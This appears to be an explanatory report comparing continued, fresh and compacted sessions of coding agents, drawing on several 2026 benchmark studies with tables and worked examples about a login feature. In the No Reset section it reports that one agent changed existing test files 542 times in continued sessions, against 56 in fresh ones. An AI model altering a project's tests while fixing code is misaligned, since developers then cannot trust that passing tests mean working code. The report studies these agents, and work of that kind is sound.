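A fair test of context length has to give the same model the same task with different amounts of text in its window. For the login feature, a researcher could write 100 questions and ask each one with 20,000, 100,000 and 400,000 tokens of session history. The files needed for the answers would be present every time, and the rest would be material that real sessions produce, such as test output and old versions of files. Blank space and essays are convenient filler, but they contain little that a model could mistake for the right answer.

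Using the same questions at every size makes the result much more precise. Suppose the agent gets 80 of 100 right with the short history and 70 with the long one. If the questions were different each time, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would be about −2 to 22 points, so there might be no real drop. With the same questions, the researcher can see which answers changed. If 12 went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, the interval narrows to about 3 to 17 points. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends this item-by-item comparison for coding agents in general.

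Each question also needs several runs, because agents don't give the same answer every time. If an agent has a 75% chance of answering a question correctly, two runs under identical conditions will produce different answers more than a third of the time, so a single changed answer is weak evidence of which parts of the feature the agent has lost track of.

LOCA-bench comes close to this design. It sets the same task at seven sizes, but its five versions of each task contain different data, so they are not repeat runs. Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only how much the extra text hurts performance. The popular claim is that the extra text helps because it is about the feature, and testing that claim requires an experiment in which the agent has something to learn.

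### Asking an agent to draw the code

Sapunov (2026), in *Theory of Code Space*, set up such an experiment in March 2026. A program generated three small Python codebases, each of which processes data in stages. They had 27 to 30 modules, in effect files, with 70 to 84 links between them. About two-thirds of the links were import statements, which a reader can see by opening the file. The rest took more work to find:

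- calls from a function in one file to a function in another
- data passing from one stage to the next
- stages that the program loads by name from a configuration file

The files had uninformative names such as mod_a.py, and a few were leftovers that the program no longer used. Each codebase also had 15 or 16 planted design rules. For example, no stage may import another directly.

An agent had 20 actions to explore the code. It could list a folder, open a file, search for a word, or look up the short description of a single function. Searches returned locations but no code, so the agent had to decide which files to open. After every three actions, the harness prompted the agent for a map of the code in a fixed format, listing the files it knew about, the links between them and the type of each link, the design rules, and the parts it hadn't explored. Producing a map didn't count as an action,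 and in the standard setup each map stayed in the conversation.

Sapunov scored the links with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the links on the map that are real, and recall is the share of the real links that are on the map. Suppose the login feature has 10 links, and an agent lists 8, of which 6 are real. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and its recall is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, or 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67. An agent can't get a high F1 by listing only the one link it is sure of, or by listing every link it can think of.

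The experiment tested six models, along with some simple programs that explored by fixed rules and copied out the import statements they found. One program opened files at random, and another opened the configuration files first.

| Explorer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.782 | 0.597 | 0.676 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.983 | 0.502 | 0.664 |
| Program, configuration files first | 0.736 | 0.475 | 0.577 |
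| Program, random files | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.538 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.642 | 0.373 | 0.470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.764 | 0.212 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.000 | 0.138 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.897 | 0.080 | 0.147 |

The two best models got almost the same F1 in different ways. In a codebase with 70 links, GPT-5.3-Codex's averages correspond to listing about 53 links, of which 42 are real. Claude Sonnet 4.6's correspond to listing about 36, of which 35 are real, so a developer could trust nearly every link it lists but would be missing half of the real ones.

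Four of the six models did worse than a program that opened files at random. That program has no understanding of the code, yet its score rose from 0.056 with 10 actions to 0.538 with 20 and 0.632 with 25. A rising score is therefore weak evidence of growing understanding, because opening more files reveals more import statements.

The less obvious links are more informative. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both found all 19 links that run through a configuration file, which the random program always missed. GPT-5.3-Codex also found 31% of the data flows, while Claude found none, although it had read the file that directs the flow. No model found more than 18% of the function calls between files. An agent needs to know those calls to predict the effect of a change, so even the best maps would have been a poor basis for such predictions.

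### Maps that grew and maps that collapsed

The repeated maps show differences that a single test at the end would miss. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved steadily as they read. Claude was ahead on average over the run, but GPT-5.3-Codex was slightly ahead at the end. Gemini 2.5 Flash learned less but never dropped a correct link once it had listed it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model than 2.5 Flash, built a map with an F1 of 0.33 by the ninth action and then lost 12 correct links in a single step. Gemini 3 Flash listed only the three to five files it had looked at most recently, so its map hardly grew. Gemini 3.1 Pro accumulated links steadily in one codebase but fell to zero in another.

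Gemini 2.5 Pro's earlier map was still in the conversation and it could have copied the links from there, so forgetting may not explain why it left them out. Sapunov suggests that the unstable models may have treated each request as a call for a new summary instead of updating the old one. If so, their maps may have left out some of what they had learned, and their code might have been better than their maps. A developer who asks such an agent to explain the architecture could still get an incomplete answer.

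The results are mixed on whether an agent's understanding grows with the tokens it uses. The claim fits the two best models over these 20 actions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's map was worse at the end than halfway through. There is no sign that larger models are less prone to this decline.

### Exploring the code or receiving all of it

Sapunov also tested whether it matters how the code gets into the context window. Two of the models received every file at once and drew a single map. In other conditions, they received a recording of an earlier exploration or the 20 files with the most links.

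| How the model received the code | GPT-5.3-Codex, F1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own exploration | 0.676 | 0.469 |
| All files at once | 0.457 | 0.696 |
| Recording of an earlier exploration | 0.665 | 0.561 |
| Best-connected files, one at a time | 0.737 | 0.641 |

GPT-5.3-Codex produced a better map after opening about 15 files than after receiving all 27 to 30. Sapunov's likely explanation is information overload, which would support letting an agent explore a project on its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when it received all the files. It also did better with a recording of GPT-5.3-Codex's exploration than with its own, so its weakness seems to have been choosing what to read.

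Note-taking may also explain the GPT-5.3-Codex result. The exploring agent drew a map every three actions and could look back at earlier ones, while the agent that received everything at once drew only one. When Sapunov ran the exploration without intermediate maps, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.538, much closer to the 0.457 it scored when given everything at once. In both conditions, scores differed between the three codebases by more than this gap. More than half of the apparent advantage of exploring may therefore have come from taking notes. The conclusion for Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't change, since it scored 0.480 without intermediate maps, still far below the 0.696 it scored when given everything at once.

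### Earlier maps as notes

Sapunov compared three versions of the exploration to find out whether the notes helped. In the first, the agent's maps stayed in the conversation. In the second, the agent drew only a final map. In the third, it drew the maps, but the harness removed each one afterwards.

| | GPT-5.3-Codex, links | Gemini 2.5 Flash, links | GPT-5.3-Codex, design rules | Gemini 2.5 Flash, design rules |
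|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps kept | 0.676 | 0.469 | 0.739 | 0.516 |
| Final map only | 0.538 | 0.480 | 0.570 | 0.273 |
| Maps drawn, then removed | 0.464 | 0.401 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

Keeping the maps in context raised GPT-5.3-Codex's F1 for links by 0.138. Drawing maps and then losing them gave worse results than drawing none, so the benefit came from having the notes available, not from writing them. This fits the idea that a structure is easier for models to use when it is stated explicitly than when it is scattered through the context window.

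Keeping its maps did not improve Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on links, but it nearly doubled its score on design rules. Sapunov concludes that the model used the maps to reason across files. But it scored almost as well on design rules when the harness discarded the maps. Being asked about the rules repeatedly may have helped more than seeing the old answers, although with only three codebases and large differences between them, neither explanation is certain.

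The maps also changed what the agents did. In one codebase, after Sapunov improved the wording of the map request, GPT-5.3-Codex opened four more of the processing stages, apparently because the more structured map exposed gaps in its knowledge. Its F1 score on that codebase rose from 0.392 to 0.636. An agent that nobody asks for a map may therefore understand less of the code than these scores suggest, though a developer can easily request one.

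### How far these results reach

The wording of the prompt had a surprisingly large effect everywhere. With the first version, every model scored zero on design rules. After Sapunov added definitions and worked examples, the three best models scored between 0.52 and 0.78. On links, the new prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 by 0.141 and GPT-5.3-Codex's by 0.113, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's by only 0.025. Differences of this size match many of the differences between models.

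The marking was also strict, so the low scores partly measure how well a model follows a format. A link counted only if the agent gave both files and the type of link exactly, and an agent that named the right function inside the right file got no credit. Of the 40 wrong links that Sapunov checked from Gemini 2.5 Flash, only two were made up. Nearly half had the wrong type, often because the code both imported and called the same thing.

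Each model explored each codebase only once, so a repeat could change the ranking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's collapse might be less typical than it looks. All three codebases were artificial Python programs with the same basic design, no separate documentation and file names that didn't indicate what the files did. A real project usually has a README and descriptive file names like login_tokens.py, which should help the agent, but it also has years of irregularities that a generator doesn't produce. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have since had several successors, and newer models may well keep more stable maps.

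The sessions were also short. At 2,000 tokens per action, as in the earlier example, 20 actions would add about 40,000 tokens, a tenth of what a long session accumulates. The experiment covers the stage when an agent is still getting to know the code, which is when reading should help most. A codebase of 30 files has limited structure to discover. Once an agent has found it, the agent gains little from another 300,000 tokens of edits and test output, and its main problem is keeping its map of the code accurate as the code changes.

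Sapunov's software has a test mode that alters the code partway through and checks whether the agent corrects its map. The mode includes a control in which the agent sees apparent evidence of a change that never happened. The published results don't cover this mode. All the agents in the experiment explored code that didn't change, whereas in a real session the agent itself would be changing the code.

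## Experiments comparing a continued session with a fresh one

When an agent works on a feature for hours, it builds up both a conversation and a body of code, and a fresh session clears only the conversation. So if an agent does badly on its fifth change to a login feature, the cause could be 400,000 tokens of confusing history or four earlier changes that were each slightly wrong.

To tell these causes apart, researchers have to vary one and hold the other fixed. They can give an agent either correct code or the code it wrote itself, with its earlier conversation either kept or cleared. If an agent's understanding grows with the tokens it uses, agents that keep their conversation should do better on the same code than agents that start with an empty one.

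### Three bugs in a row

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, arranged 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, ordered by date. Nearly every chain has three bugs, and their fixes overlap in the files, functions or classes they change. What an agent does about the first bug can therefore help or hurt with the next. Seven models attempted the chains in three modes:

- Correct code with a fresh conversation. Before each bug, the harness installs the developers' real fixes for the earlier bugs, along with their tests.
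- The agent's own code with a fresh conversation. The agent works on whatever its earlier fixes left behind, but starts each bug with an empty conversation.
- The agent's own code with the conversation kept. The agent also has its messages and tool results from the earlier bugs, including the dead ends.

Suppose a chain is about the login feature, and the third bug is that logging out a lost phone logs out every device. In the first mode, the agent starts from code in which the project's developers have already fixed the first two bugs. In the other two modes, it starts from code with its own earlier fixes, which may be wrong. An attempt succeeds only if all the tests for that bug pass.

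Each model worked with three versions of the harness. One kept the full history, one summarised it, and one had subagents read and edit files. Across all models and versions, agents fixed an average of 58.9% of the bugs on correct code, 36.5% on their own code with a fresh conversation, and 36.9% on their own code with the conversation kept. Keeping the conversation raised the fix rate by 0.4 percentage points, or about one bug in 304.

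The full-history results are the most relevant here, because in that version the agent really did keep everything.

| Model (full-history harness) | Correct code, fresh | Own code, fresh | Own code, kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.1% | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 64.8% | 45.1% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.8% | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.5% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
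| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8% | 36.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.8% | 29.6% | 28.6% |

Five of the seven models did worse with their history than without it. Most of these differences amount to only a few bugs and could easily be due to chance, so the history probably made little difference. Opus 4.5, which scored 5.5 points lower with its history, might be an exception.

GPT-5.5 was the only model whose average score clearly rose when the conversation was kept, from 42.2% to 46.8% across the three harnesses. The gain came entirely from the summarising harness (42.4% to 49.7%) and the subagent harness (35.2% to 43.4%). But with a fresh conversation, both harnesses had lowered its score compared with the plain harness, where it scored 49.0%, about the same as its best result with a kept conversation. The history may only have made up for the drop caused by the more elaborate harnesses.

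GPT-5.5's gain was largest on the third bug in a chain, where its success rate rose from 28.2% to 37.8%. This is one hint that useful evidence may have been accumulating. However, the other models showed nothing comparable, and picking out the best of seven models makes a lucky result more likely.

The sessions were also short. With the full-history harness, context peaked at an average of about 48,000 tokens when each bug had a fresh conversation and 64,000 when the agent kept its conversation, so the experiment tested the value of roughly 16,000 extra tokens. It can't show what happens at 400,000. It is still weak evidence against the popular view. The earlier bugs were in the same part of the code and the history was too short to do much harm, so if remembering the work were a large advantage, it should have been at least partly visible.

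### Damage that a longer memory can't undo

The large drop in success in ChainSWE came from the code the model inherited from its own earlier work. On the first bug of a chain, when there was no earlier work to inherit, Opus 4.7 succeeded 60.0% of the time in both fresh-conversation modes. On the third bug, it succeeded 72.0% of the time when it started from correct code and 24.0% when it started from its own code.

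Jin and colleagues call a bug a "chain error" if an agent fixes it on correct code but fails to fix it on code the agent has already changed. With the full-history harness, 318 of the 663 failures on second and third bugs were chain errors. When the researchers could trace a chain error to a single file, the usual cause was an earlier fix that did too little. In one chain, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a script that reproduced the second bug but never changed the file that contained it. It then failed on the third bug, which it could fix when someone else had repaired the second.

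Less often, an earlier fix changed too much. GPT-5.5 once changed an extra file while fixing the second bug. The third bug required a change to the same file, and four tests that had been passing began to fail.

Keeping the conversation doesn't repair any of this. It could help if the agent had written down that a fix was incomplete, but the agents didn't see the hidden tests between bugs, so they would usually have recorded a faulty fix as finished.

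The size of the damage is uncertain. Agents on correct code had extra help, because they were given the developers' tests as well as their fixes. Jin and colleagues also kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had solved more than half the bugs on correct code, which favoured that mode. Some chain errors must also be due to chance. If an agent fixes a certain bug half the time, whichever code it starts from, it will succeed on correct code and fail on its own code in a quarter of paired attempts.

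A more serious problem is that the paper's figures are inconsistent. An appendix splits the results by the dataset each bug came from, again averaging over all models and harnesses. The drop from correct code to the agent's own code is at most 10.8 points in every group, so no average of the groups could produce the 22-point drop in the main results. The appendix results still show that the code matters and that keeping the conversation changes little, but the exact size of the drop remains uncertain until someone reconciles the two sets of figures.

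### The same code with a longer memory

Repairing the code before every task isolates the effect of the conversation more cleanly. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 40 real issues from one project in a single session. Before each issue, the harness replaced the code with the project's own version from just before developers fixed that issue. This removed any damage the agent had done but kept its conversation and personal files. The agents attempted 420 issues from 11 projects, three times each, and the researchers compared the results with fresh sessions on the same issues.

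In continued sessions with a 200,000-token window, summarized when it filled up, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved almost exactly as many issues as in fresh sessions, with differences of 0.8 points or less. DeepSeek v4 Pro, which did about as well as the other two in fresh sessions, lost 5.3 to 6.3 points in each of the study's three sets of tasks, including this one.

The agents did learn something from the earlier issues. All three models looked at 24–32% fewer files than in fresh sessions and made their first edit sooner. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 seem to have gained real knowledge of the project, since they skipped much of the exploring and solved no fewer issues. This is probably the best experimental evidence for the popular view. But the knowledge only reduced the work on each issue, and a fresh agent could reach the same success rate by reading the files again.

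Some of the saving came from carelessness. In continued sessions, DeepSeek v4 Pro made broad edits early and changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times in fresh sessions. GPT-5.4 solved issues less consistently. Its average success rate barely changed, but the share of issues it solved on all three attempts fell by 7.6 percentage points.

Froger and colleagues saw a bad assumption spread between tasks in a separate experiment, where agents acted as personal assistants. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed on disk, and the agent reused it for later tasks, although nothing guaranteed that 130 was enough. Across three models, agents completed 77.2% of tasks with scripts that had a fixed limit like this and 86.7% with scripts that checked they had fetched everything. The agents chose which kind of script to write,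 so part of the gap could be because they used fixed limits on harder tasks.

The researchers then enlarged the window to a million tokens, so that agents kept up to 900,000 tokens of unsummarised history. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the sessions that developers argue about. Every model scored lower than it did in fresh sessions, GPT-5.4 by 4.3 points, Opus 4.6 by 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro by 15.1. The code was correct at the start of every issue, so damage from earlier issues can't explain the losses.

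The design somewhat disadvantages the agent that keeps its conversation. That agent remembers writing fixes that are no longer in the code, and its memory of other files may also be out of date. The harness notifies it of each switch, but a real session on one feature would have fewer switches.

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 also have several successors, and models seem able to learn to handle a long history, so a current model with the right training might lose nothing at 900,000 tokens. Froger and colleagues trained a small model, Muse Glimmer-30B, on personal-assistant tasks inside long sessions. On the coding issues, which were not in its training, it scored 6.0 points lower in a continued session than in fresh ones. For a copy trained on the same kind of tasks one at a time, the drop was 21.9 points.

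The content of a session's history matters as well as its length. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 coding tasks whose requirements arrived in stages. In one version, the agent worked through the stages without interruption. In the other, it had to start or continue four other tasks from the same project between stages. Each task had its own copy of the code, so work on one couldn't damage another. Both versions were continued sessions that differed only in the conversation.

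The interruptions lowered success by an average of 11.5 points across seven agents, with drops ranging from 6.0 to 15.0 points. Agents mixed up the requirements of different tasks and lost track of their progress. A module that picked out the current task's history and kept a short summary of its progress raised success by 5.5 to 15.5 points, depending on the model. The researchers chose the tasks partly based on earlier results on them, so the drop from interruptions may be smaller in ordinary work. The result still fits the idea that material about similar code distracts agents more than obvious filler does. An agent that has spent the morning on password resets may bring some of that task's requirements into the login-key feature in the afternoon.

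### Starting again after eight hours

None of these experiments shows what happens when an agent has worked on a single program all day. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) studied that situation in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, as part of a larger project on subagents. Their agents had to rewrite a program from scratch, using its documentation and a copy they could run but were not allowed to take apart. Hidden tests compared the new program's behaviour with the original's, and the score was the share of tests passed.

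In the extended runs, the harness sent an agent back to work whenever it declared itself finished, until a budget of up to 20 hours ran out. The agents worked in Codex on three programs:

- delta, which displays the differences between versions of a file
- lightningcss, which compresses the style sheets that control how web pages look
- solar, a compiler for Solidity, a programming language for blockchains

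After 8 to 12 hours, when the score was rising only slowly, the researchers continued from the agent's code in two ways. They resumed the old session, with the product's usual automatic compaction, and they separately ran a chain of fresh sessions. In the chain, the harness cleared the conversation every three hours and a new session carried on from the existing code. The researchers did this for three programs with each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, for a total of six comparisons. Both sides of each comparison started with exactly the same code.

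The fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons. This is surprising, because a fresh session first has to find out what the program does, while a continued one can start work immediately. If neither had an advantage, the fresh sessions would lead in all six comparisons only one time in 64.

But the lead was usually tiny. It was between 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Sol, and about half a point on two of the programs with GPT-6.1 Sol. The final scores were close in five of the six comparisons. Two runs of the same setup can differ by 3 to 8 points, so the late differences in those five mean little.

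The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol on delta, where the fresh sessions led by 3.5 points after an hour and finished well ahead. Lyu and colleagues traced what each session was doing. After 8.2 hours, the program passed 776 of 949 hidden tests. Most of the agent's own checks agreed with the original program, and its context listed one unfinished item, syntax highlighting (colouring code according to its programming language). The agent had stored examples of the original's colours for many languages and kept comparing its output with them.

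Over the next hour, the resumed session ran 55 comparisons with the original program, and 52 of them were about this colouring. It edited seven functions, almost all in the highlighting code. Its set of passing tests didn't change. Of the 173 failing tests, only one concerned the highlighting of programming languages.

The two fresh sessions read the implementation notes and the manual, then wrote new comparisons that covered the program's options and styles.

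| First hour after the restart | Resumed session | Fresh session 1 | Fresh session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features compared with the original | 6 | 37 | 22 |
| Functions changed | 7 | 23 | 26 |
| Hidden tests gained | 0 | 19 | 48 |

For example, one group of 19 tests covered a command that shows the available colour themes. Six hours later, the resumed session passed the same tests as it had at the start. When each side had cost $153 in total, the two chains had reached 91.7% and 89.3%, compared with 82.5% for the session that kept its conversation.

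The old session probably held more information about syntax highlighting than either new one, but the agent had lost track of how small a part of the program highlighting was. This looks like the anchoring problem, except that the agent stuck to an early choice of what to work on rather than to a wrong explanation. An agent can use an hour's worth of tokens on a small part of the program that is already nearly right.

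Compaction may have contributed to the narrowing, since the resumed session summarised its context two and a half minutes after the restart. The narrowing had begun earlier, though, as 34 of the session's 83 comparisons (41%) in the previous three hours were already about highlighting. That share then rose to 95%, perhaps because the summary kept the unfinished item and dropped most of the rest. This is only a guess, because there was just one resumed run.

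The fresh sessions had the notes that the old session had left with the code, so they started with some of its knowledge but without its preoccupation. The comparison doesn't show whether an instruction from the user, such as "leave highlighting alone and test the other options", would have helped the old session just as much.

The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got stuck on delta in a similar way. Once its output matched all the examples that came with the task, it began making up its own examples, and eventually wrote a generator of 500 random cases in eight mock languages. It spent most of its last six hours fixing generated cases. Between 10.5 and 20 hours, the number of passing tests rose from 706 to 714. But fresh sessions helped little here. Two chains gained 25 and 43 tests over 12 hours, which is within the normal variation between runs.

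Several features of the study limit how far its results apply. Each side of a comparison had only one or two runs. The researchers did not choose the three programs at random, and they picked delta because a single agent had done especially badly on it, so the effect there is probably larger than usual. They tested chains of fresh sessions only in Codex. The agent could also check any behaviour against a working original, which can help a fresh agent recover quickly. Most real projects don't have such a reference.

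### Code that gets harder to extend

On delta, GPT-5.6 Sol had put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file. Every fresh session had to work with that file, however clear its context was. Even when an agent's code passes all its tests, it can contain other obstacles, such as copied passages or one function that does far too much.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how such problems build up. It contains 36 programming problems with 196 steps in total. At the first step of each problem, an agent writes a program from scratch, and at each later step it extends its own code to meet a new requirement. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later steps add support for more programming languages, searches for patterns in the structure of code, and automatic corrections. Each step starts with an empty conversation, so only the code carries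 over.

They tested 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. No model got through every step of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of steps. Those tests include ones from earlier steps, so a single early mistake can make every later step fail. Without the earlier tests, GPT-5.5 passed at 28.1% of steps.

The researchers also measured what they call structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity in its most complicated functions. A function's "mass" is its cyclomatic complexity (roughly the number of branches plus one) times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10.

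Suppose the login program has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines. Each has a mass of 4 × √16 = 16, so together they have 160. The program also has one large function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, for a mass of 16 × √100 = 160. Erosion is then 160/320, or 0.50. If an agent adds the lost-phone feature by putting eight more branches and 44 more lines into the large function, that function's mass rises to 24 × √144 = 288 and erosion rises to 0.64. If the agent instead puts the 44 lines into two new functions of equal length, each with a complexity of 4, erosion falls to about 0.45.

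Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one eight-step problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240. The average erosion in the agents' code was 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code as it did per sampled change in those projects. This comparison of speeds is rough because each benchmark step adds a whole new requirement, while many changes to a real project are small.

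In SlopCodeBench, agents passed all of a step's core tests, the ones for behaviour stated in the requirements, 64.6% of the time at the start of a problem and 35.5% by the end. The cost per step more than doubled. Eroded code may have made later changes fail, but the later steps may also have been harder. SlopCodeBench can't separate these explanations because it lacks the control that makes ChainSWE informative, a condition in which agents receive good code for the earlier steps.

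There is also some evidence against the conclusion. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad coding habits, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which it passed all the tests also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The extra instructions may have distracted it from the task, but tidier code evidently didn't make it more successful over these few steps. The benefit of tidy code might appear only in larger programs.

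Newer models may write code that is easier to extend. In the extended runs that Lyu and colleagues compared, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone typically kept its whole program in a single file, while GPT-6.1 Sol spread its code over 21 files. The typical average complexity per function fell from 25.6 to 17.6, still well above the original programs' average of 4.5.

### Telling a bad conversation from bad code

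Comparisons that start from identical code give the best evidence about the effect of keeping the conversation. No Reset restores the code before every issue, and Lyu and colleagues gave the continued and fresh agents the same saved program. ChainSWE is a little less controlled, because an agent that keeps its conversation may fix the second bug differently and then start the third with different code. Keeping the conversation did not raise success across models in any of these experiments. It did little harm in short or regularly summarised sessions, and more when the history grew very long.

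This counts against the idea that an agent understands a feature better simply because it has spent more tokens on it. But the tasks gave resumed sessions few chances to show an advantage, because a fair benchmark has to include what a newcomer needs, whether in the code, the issue description or the reference program. A developer's real request may depend on information that was never written down. If the user explained in the morning why sixty seconds was too long for a retired key, and nobody recorded the reason, only the resumed session would have it that afternoon. An experiment on such requests might well favour the resumed session.

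The experiments also measured only one of the five senses of understanding, the ability to change the code successfully. The agents didn't have to explain the design or predict the effect of a change. An agent in a continued session might explain the design better, since the session contains the reasons for past choices, even if it is no better at the next edit.

A developer whose agent is struggling can use the researchers' method by giving the same request to two fresh sessions, one on the current code and one on a version from before the trouble began. If the agent succeeds on the current code, the old conversation was probably the problem. If it succeeds only on the earlier version, the problem is probably in the code, and clearing the conversation won't help until someone repairs or reverts the bad changes. Since results vary from run to run, each version is worth trying more than once.

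## Experiments on sessions that are summarised and carried on

When an agent works all day, the harness usually compacts the session into a summary rather than keeping the whole conversation or starting an empty one. This often happens many times, and any understanding the agent has built up carries over only if each summary preserves it.

### What happens when the window fills

The harness counts tokens as the agent works and starts a compaction when the total passes a threshold. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual threshold at 90–95% of the context window, though Claude Code users can set a lower one. The harness then sends the conversation to a model, usually the one that has been doing the work, with an instruction to summarise it. In OpenCode, the open-source harness that Salle and colleagues used, the summary is meant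 to cover the work done so far, the files being changed, the next steps, any user requests and constraints that should persist, and the reasons for important technical decisions.

The model's next input contains its standing instructions, the summary and a prompt to continue. Some harnesses also keep the latest messages word for word. Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file, but rules that apply only to certain files are summarised with everything else. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information discarded by a compaction no longer reaches the model in later steps. The agent can recover some of it by reopening files or rerunning tests, but not a reason that the user gave in passing and nobody wrote down.

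In an example from Anthropic's April 2026 guide, a session compacts automatically after a long stretch of debugging, and the user's next message is "now fix that other warning we saw in bar.ts." The summary may cover the debugging but omit the other warning, because the model had to predict where the work was going. The guide adds that, because of context rot, the model is at its "least intelligent point" when it writes the summary. It gives no measurements for this, and the remark may apply less to newer models that handle long inputs better.

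The guide lists five ways to go on after the agent finishes a turn:

| Option | When to use it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The task is the same and the history still matters | Rebuilding the context would cost time and money |
| Rewind to an earlier message | The agent took a wrong path | The file reads stay and the failed attempt goes |
| Compact, with a hint about what to keep | The task is the same, but old debugging fills the window | It takes little effort, and the hint steers the summary |
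| Clear and start afresh | The next task is new | The user decides exactly what carries over |
| Delegate to a subagent | The next step will produce a lot of output, and only the conclusion matters | The intermediate output stays out of the main window |

Rewinding removes the clutter of a failed attempt but also the agent's record of it, so the guide advises users to put the lesson in their next message. In the login example, the user would go back to just after the agent had read the files and write, "Don't extend the ten seconds to sixty, because the stolen-key test fails." The advice draws on Anthropic's conversations with customers, and the guide reports no experiments comparing the five options.

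### How fast the window refills

*What I Learned After Burning 3.3B Tokens on a Long Refactor*, a log published by the blogger baarse, describes a Codex session with GPT-5.5 that ran from 30 May to 3 June 2026 and compacted 87 times, about once an hour. The session processed 3.3 billion input tokens, nearly all of them repeats of earlier text. The median input was 244,000 tokens just before a compaction and 26,000 just after.

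| Calls since compaction | Median input (tokens) | Approximate growth per call since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| First call | 26,000 | – |
| 20 | 62,000 | 1,800 |
| 50 | 94,000 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 139,000 | 900 |

The window filled fastest at the start, probably because the agent was reopening files whose contents it had just lost. baarse concluded that compaction worked like a pressure valve and that restarting makes sense only when a small, accurate handoff note can replace the history. The log covers only cost and length, so it doesn't show whether the agent's work got worse.

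In a session with 87 compactions, an instruction from the first day has to survive 87 summaries. If each summary has a 99% chance of keeping it, the chance that it lasts to the end is 0.99⁸⁷, or 42%. At 95% per summary, the chance is about 1%. These figures apply only to information that exists solely in the conversation, because the agent can recover an instruction that is also in a project file.

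### Why some experiments find a benefit and others a loss

The experiments disagree partly because they compare compaction with different alternatives. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness whose components they could change one at a time. Four models attempted the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified with context windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The harness either left the growing history alone or used one of four methods: deleting old tool output, deleting it but letting the agent recall it, summarising the history, or a combination of these.

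Without any of the four methods, a run ended with an error once its window overflowed, which happened in 78.7% of runs with the smallest window and 8.7% with the largest. The methods beat this baseline by an average of 35.7 percentage points with a 32,000-token window but only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window, mostly because they let agents finish. Deleting old tool output worked about as well as summarising, so the content of the summaries can't have added much on these bugs.

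Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a gain in *AutoCompact* even when the history fitted easily. They gave a small open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, a command for compacting its own conversation. At first the model rarely used the command before running out of room, even with written rules for when to use it. The researchers therefore trained it on 1,052 practice runs in which a stronger model had corrected its timing, its summaries and its first steps after compacting, and then trained it further by rewarding successful repairs.

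With a 256,000-token window that never overflowed, the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30.4% before training to 39.6% after, and on a second set of bugs it rose from 19.5% to 24.5%. The untrained model did slightly worse (28.8% and 18.6%) when the harness forced it to compact its context at 16,000 tokens.

Training could also have made the model better at coding, so Zhang and colleagues ran the trained model again and ignored its compaction commands. With a budget of $4 per task, compacting added only 1.9 points, or nine or ten more bugs fixed out of 500, so most of the 9.2-point gain probably came from better coding. Even 1.9 points may slightly overstate the benefit, since a model trained to compact has to work in an unfamiliar way when the harness ignores its commands. With a budget of 10 cents, compacting added 19.9 points, presumably because shorter inputs are cheaper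 and let the agent take more steps before the money runs out.

The result that looks worst for compaction comes from ChainSWE, the benchmark with chains of related bugs. Once the context passed 50,000 tokens, its summarising harness kept the latest 50 messages and replaced the older ones with a summary. Jin and colleagues report that with this harness, agents' success fell by 40% when they worked from their own earlier code instead of correct code. The fall was 33% when the agents kept the raw history.

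Those percentages come from runs in which each bug started with a fresh conversation. The average full-history context in those runs peaked just below the 50,000-token threshold, so many of them probably had little or nothing to summarise. When agents kept their conversation from bug to bug, the published scores average 38% with summaries and 36% without. If summaries were destroying vital knowledge, the gap should have been wider there, because there was more to summarise. ChainSWE is therefore weak evidence that compaction does harm.

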